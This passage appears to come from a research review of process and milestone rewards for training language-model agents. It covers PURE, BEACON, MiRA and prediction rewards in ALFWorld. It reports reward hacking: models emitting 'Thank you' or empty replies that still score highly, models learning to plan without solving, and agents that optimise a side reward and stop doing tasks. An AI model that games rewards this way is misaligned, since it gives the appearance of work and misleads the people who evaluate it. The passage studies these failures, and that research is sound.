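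T1's behaviour on the benchmark is less reassuring. It used an average of 94 turns per task, compared with 32 before reinforcement learning. Its success rate rose from 58% to 78% on medium tasks, but only from 30% to 33% on hard ones. The agent passed some of the checks in eleven of its failures, and on six unsolved tasks that Yang and colleagues examined, it used between 164 and 473 turns before time ran out. An agent that persisted without a good plan would produce the same pattern. Comparing how often the agent passed easy and hard checks over the course of training would test this directly, but Yang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

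### Scoring reasoning steps instead of results

Tev and T1 run programs on what the agent has produced. A *process reward model* is a network that scores each step of a model's reasoning for correctness. It doesn't need checks written for each task, but its scores can be wrong, and a model in training can learn to write steps that score well even if they are incorrect.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies how to credit individual steps in mathematical reasoning. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. The paper's method, PURE, uses the lowest of those scores instead. Suppose a three-step answer restates the problem, plans a solution and then makes a mistake in the calculation. If the calculation scores lowest, all three steps are credited with its score.

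| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.1 | −0.6 |
| Plan a solution | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Calculate, wrongly | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Leaving out the comparison with other answers, the sum makes the model more likely to restate and plan, and less likely to calculate. Repeated over many problems, this teaches it to think about the solution without ever working it out. The minimum lowers the probability of all three steps, as a wrong final answer would. (PURE gives steps after the worst one no credit either way.)

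Adding up rewards can be a problem when an agent can earn them repeatedly for the same kind of step. A process reward model can reward a fourth planning step just as it does the first, so the total has no built-in limit. T1 also adds up rewards, but its total is limited because an agent can pass each check only once.

Using the lowest step score as the reward removes the incentive to add steps but not the incentive to avoid risky ones. Suppose the steps of a correct solution score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, and those of an answer that only plans score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. The unfinished answer has both the higher sum (2.5 to 2.0) and the higher minimum (0.8 to 0.5). A better rule for combining scores can't fully correct for a model that scores planning higher than solving.

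Training with the sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, it reached 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from a reward for correct final answers, and it took roughly 30% as many training steps to match that reward's accuracy. But at step 270 this version also began to exploit the reward. The model wrote irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or nothing at all, and still received high scores.

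Cheng and colleagues largely prevented this by also rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems. That version scored 53.3%, though almost all of its lead came from one of the five tests. Training with the sum still collapsed at step 25 when correct final answers were also rewarded. These experiments used written solutions to mathematics problems, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that act over many turns.

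### Milestones compared with final success

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable comparison in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*. They tested their method, BEACON, in ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks through text commands. During ordinary GRPO training there, 39% to 47% of attempts reached at least one milestone, such as picking up the right object, but failed the task and received no reward.

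BEACON uses milestones to split each attempt into segments. It rewards the actions that led to each milestone, giving more credit to those closer to the milestone. It compares these actions only with actions from other attempts that reached the same milestone, so a later failure does not count against a good start. A separate term rewards final success. The table shows the share of tasks solved by a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with each method under the same settings.

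| Method | ALFWorld, long tasks | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, final success only | 53.5% | 56.8% | 21.1% |
| GiGPO, no milestones | 79.5% | 65.0% | 25.8% |
| BEACON | 92.9% | 75.6% | 45.3% |

WebShop is a simulated online shop, and ScienceWorld consists of text-based science experiments. GiGPO compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts. Without using milestones, it achieved about two thirds of BEACON's gain over GRPO on long ALFWorld tasks, so much of the benefit can come from assigning credit more precisely. BEACON's lead was largest in ScienceWorld, where the environment provides a signal when a subgoal is complete. The other methods did not use this signal.

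BEACON assumes that once an agent has reached a milestone, how it got there hardly matters. This assumption is reasonable in ALFWorld, where an agent either holds an apple or doesn't. It would be less reliable for a robot whose grip on an object determines whether it can do the next step.

Wang, Gooding and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write subgoals for each website task. Their system, MiRA, trains a network to estimate progress between subgoals and adds the change in that estimate to the reward for final success. It raised Gemma3-12B's success rate on WebArena-Lite from 6.4% to 43.0%, compared with 38.8% for WebRL, an earlier system. Because this comparison is between whole systems, the subgoals may not account for all of the lead of about four points.

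The subgoals were informative but unreliable. Agents that completed all of them finished the task 79% of the time, and 40% of successful attempts missed at least one. Giving more weight to the progress reward lowered the success rate. Wang, Gooding and colleagues state that their reward does not preserve the best policy, partly because it leaves out the discount factor that potential-based shaping requires.

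The case for intermediate rewards is stronger when success is extremely rare. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) rewards a model for reaching intermediate points in its reasoning. In its simulated task, earning the final reward once would take more than 12 million samples, and methods that used only that reward learned nothing.

### When a small extra reward takes over

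The clearest negative result involves a reward for prediction rather than progress. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), agents in ALFWorld predicted what they would observe next, including their location and whether any objects would be visible. A program checked each prediction, and the agent received 0.1 times the change in its accuracy. Over a whole attempt, this reward could add at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing the task.

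All eleven runs that kept this reward and used GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Reducing the reward's scaling factor from 0.1 to 0.01 did not help, because the division cancels the factor whenever every attempt in a group fails.

Without that division, success returned only to the level of training with no prediction reward. Rewarding improvements in accuracy avoided the collapse but still hurt the agents' performance. Across ALFWorld and WebShop, no version of the prediction reward measurably beat its matched baseline, so in these experiments a denser reward either did harm or did not help.

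Agents in the baseline runs did not collapse, although they received a similarly small penalty for invalid actions and the division magnified it too. The danger therefore depends on what the small reward measures. Hu and colleagues argue that Tev is safe because its score measures exact progress towards the correct result. This is plausible, but it requires an answer to check against, which most real tasks lack.

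*HIPIF* (2026) is more cautious. Its agents propose their own subgoals and receive no bonus for completing them, only penalties for steps that the environment shows to be clearly wrong. They therefore gain nothing by proposing easy subgoals. But two failed attempts without obvious errors earn the same reward, even if one was nearly finished.
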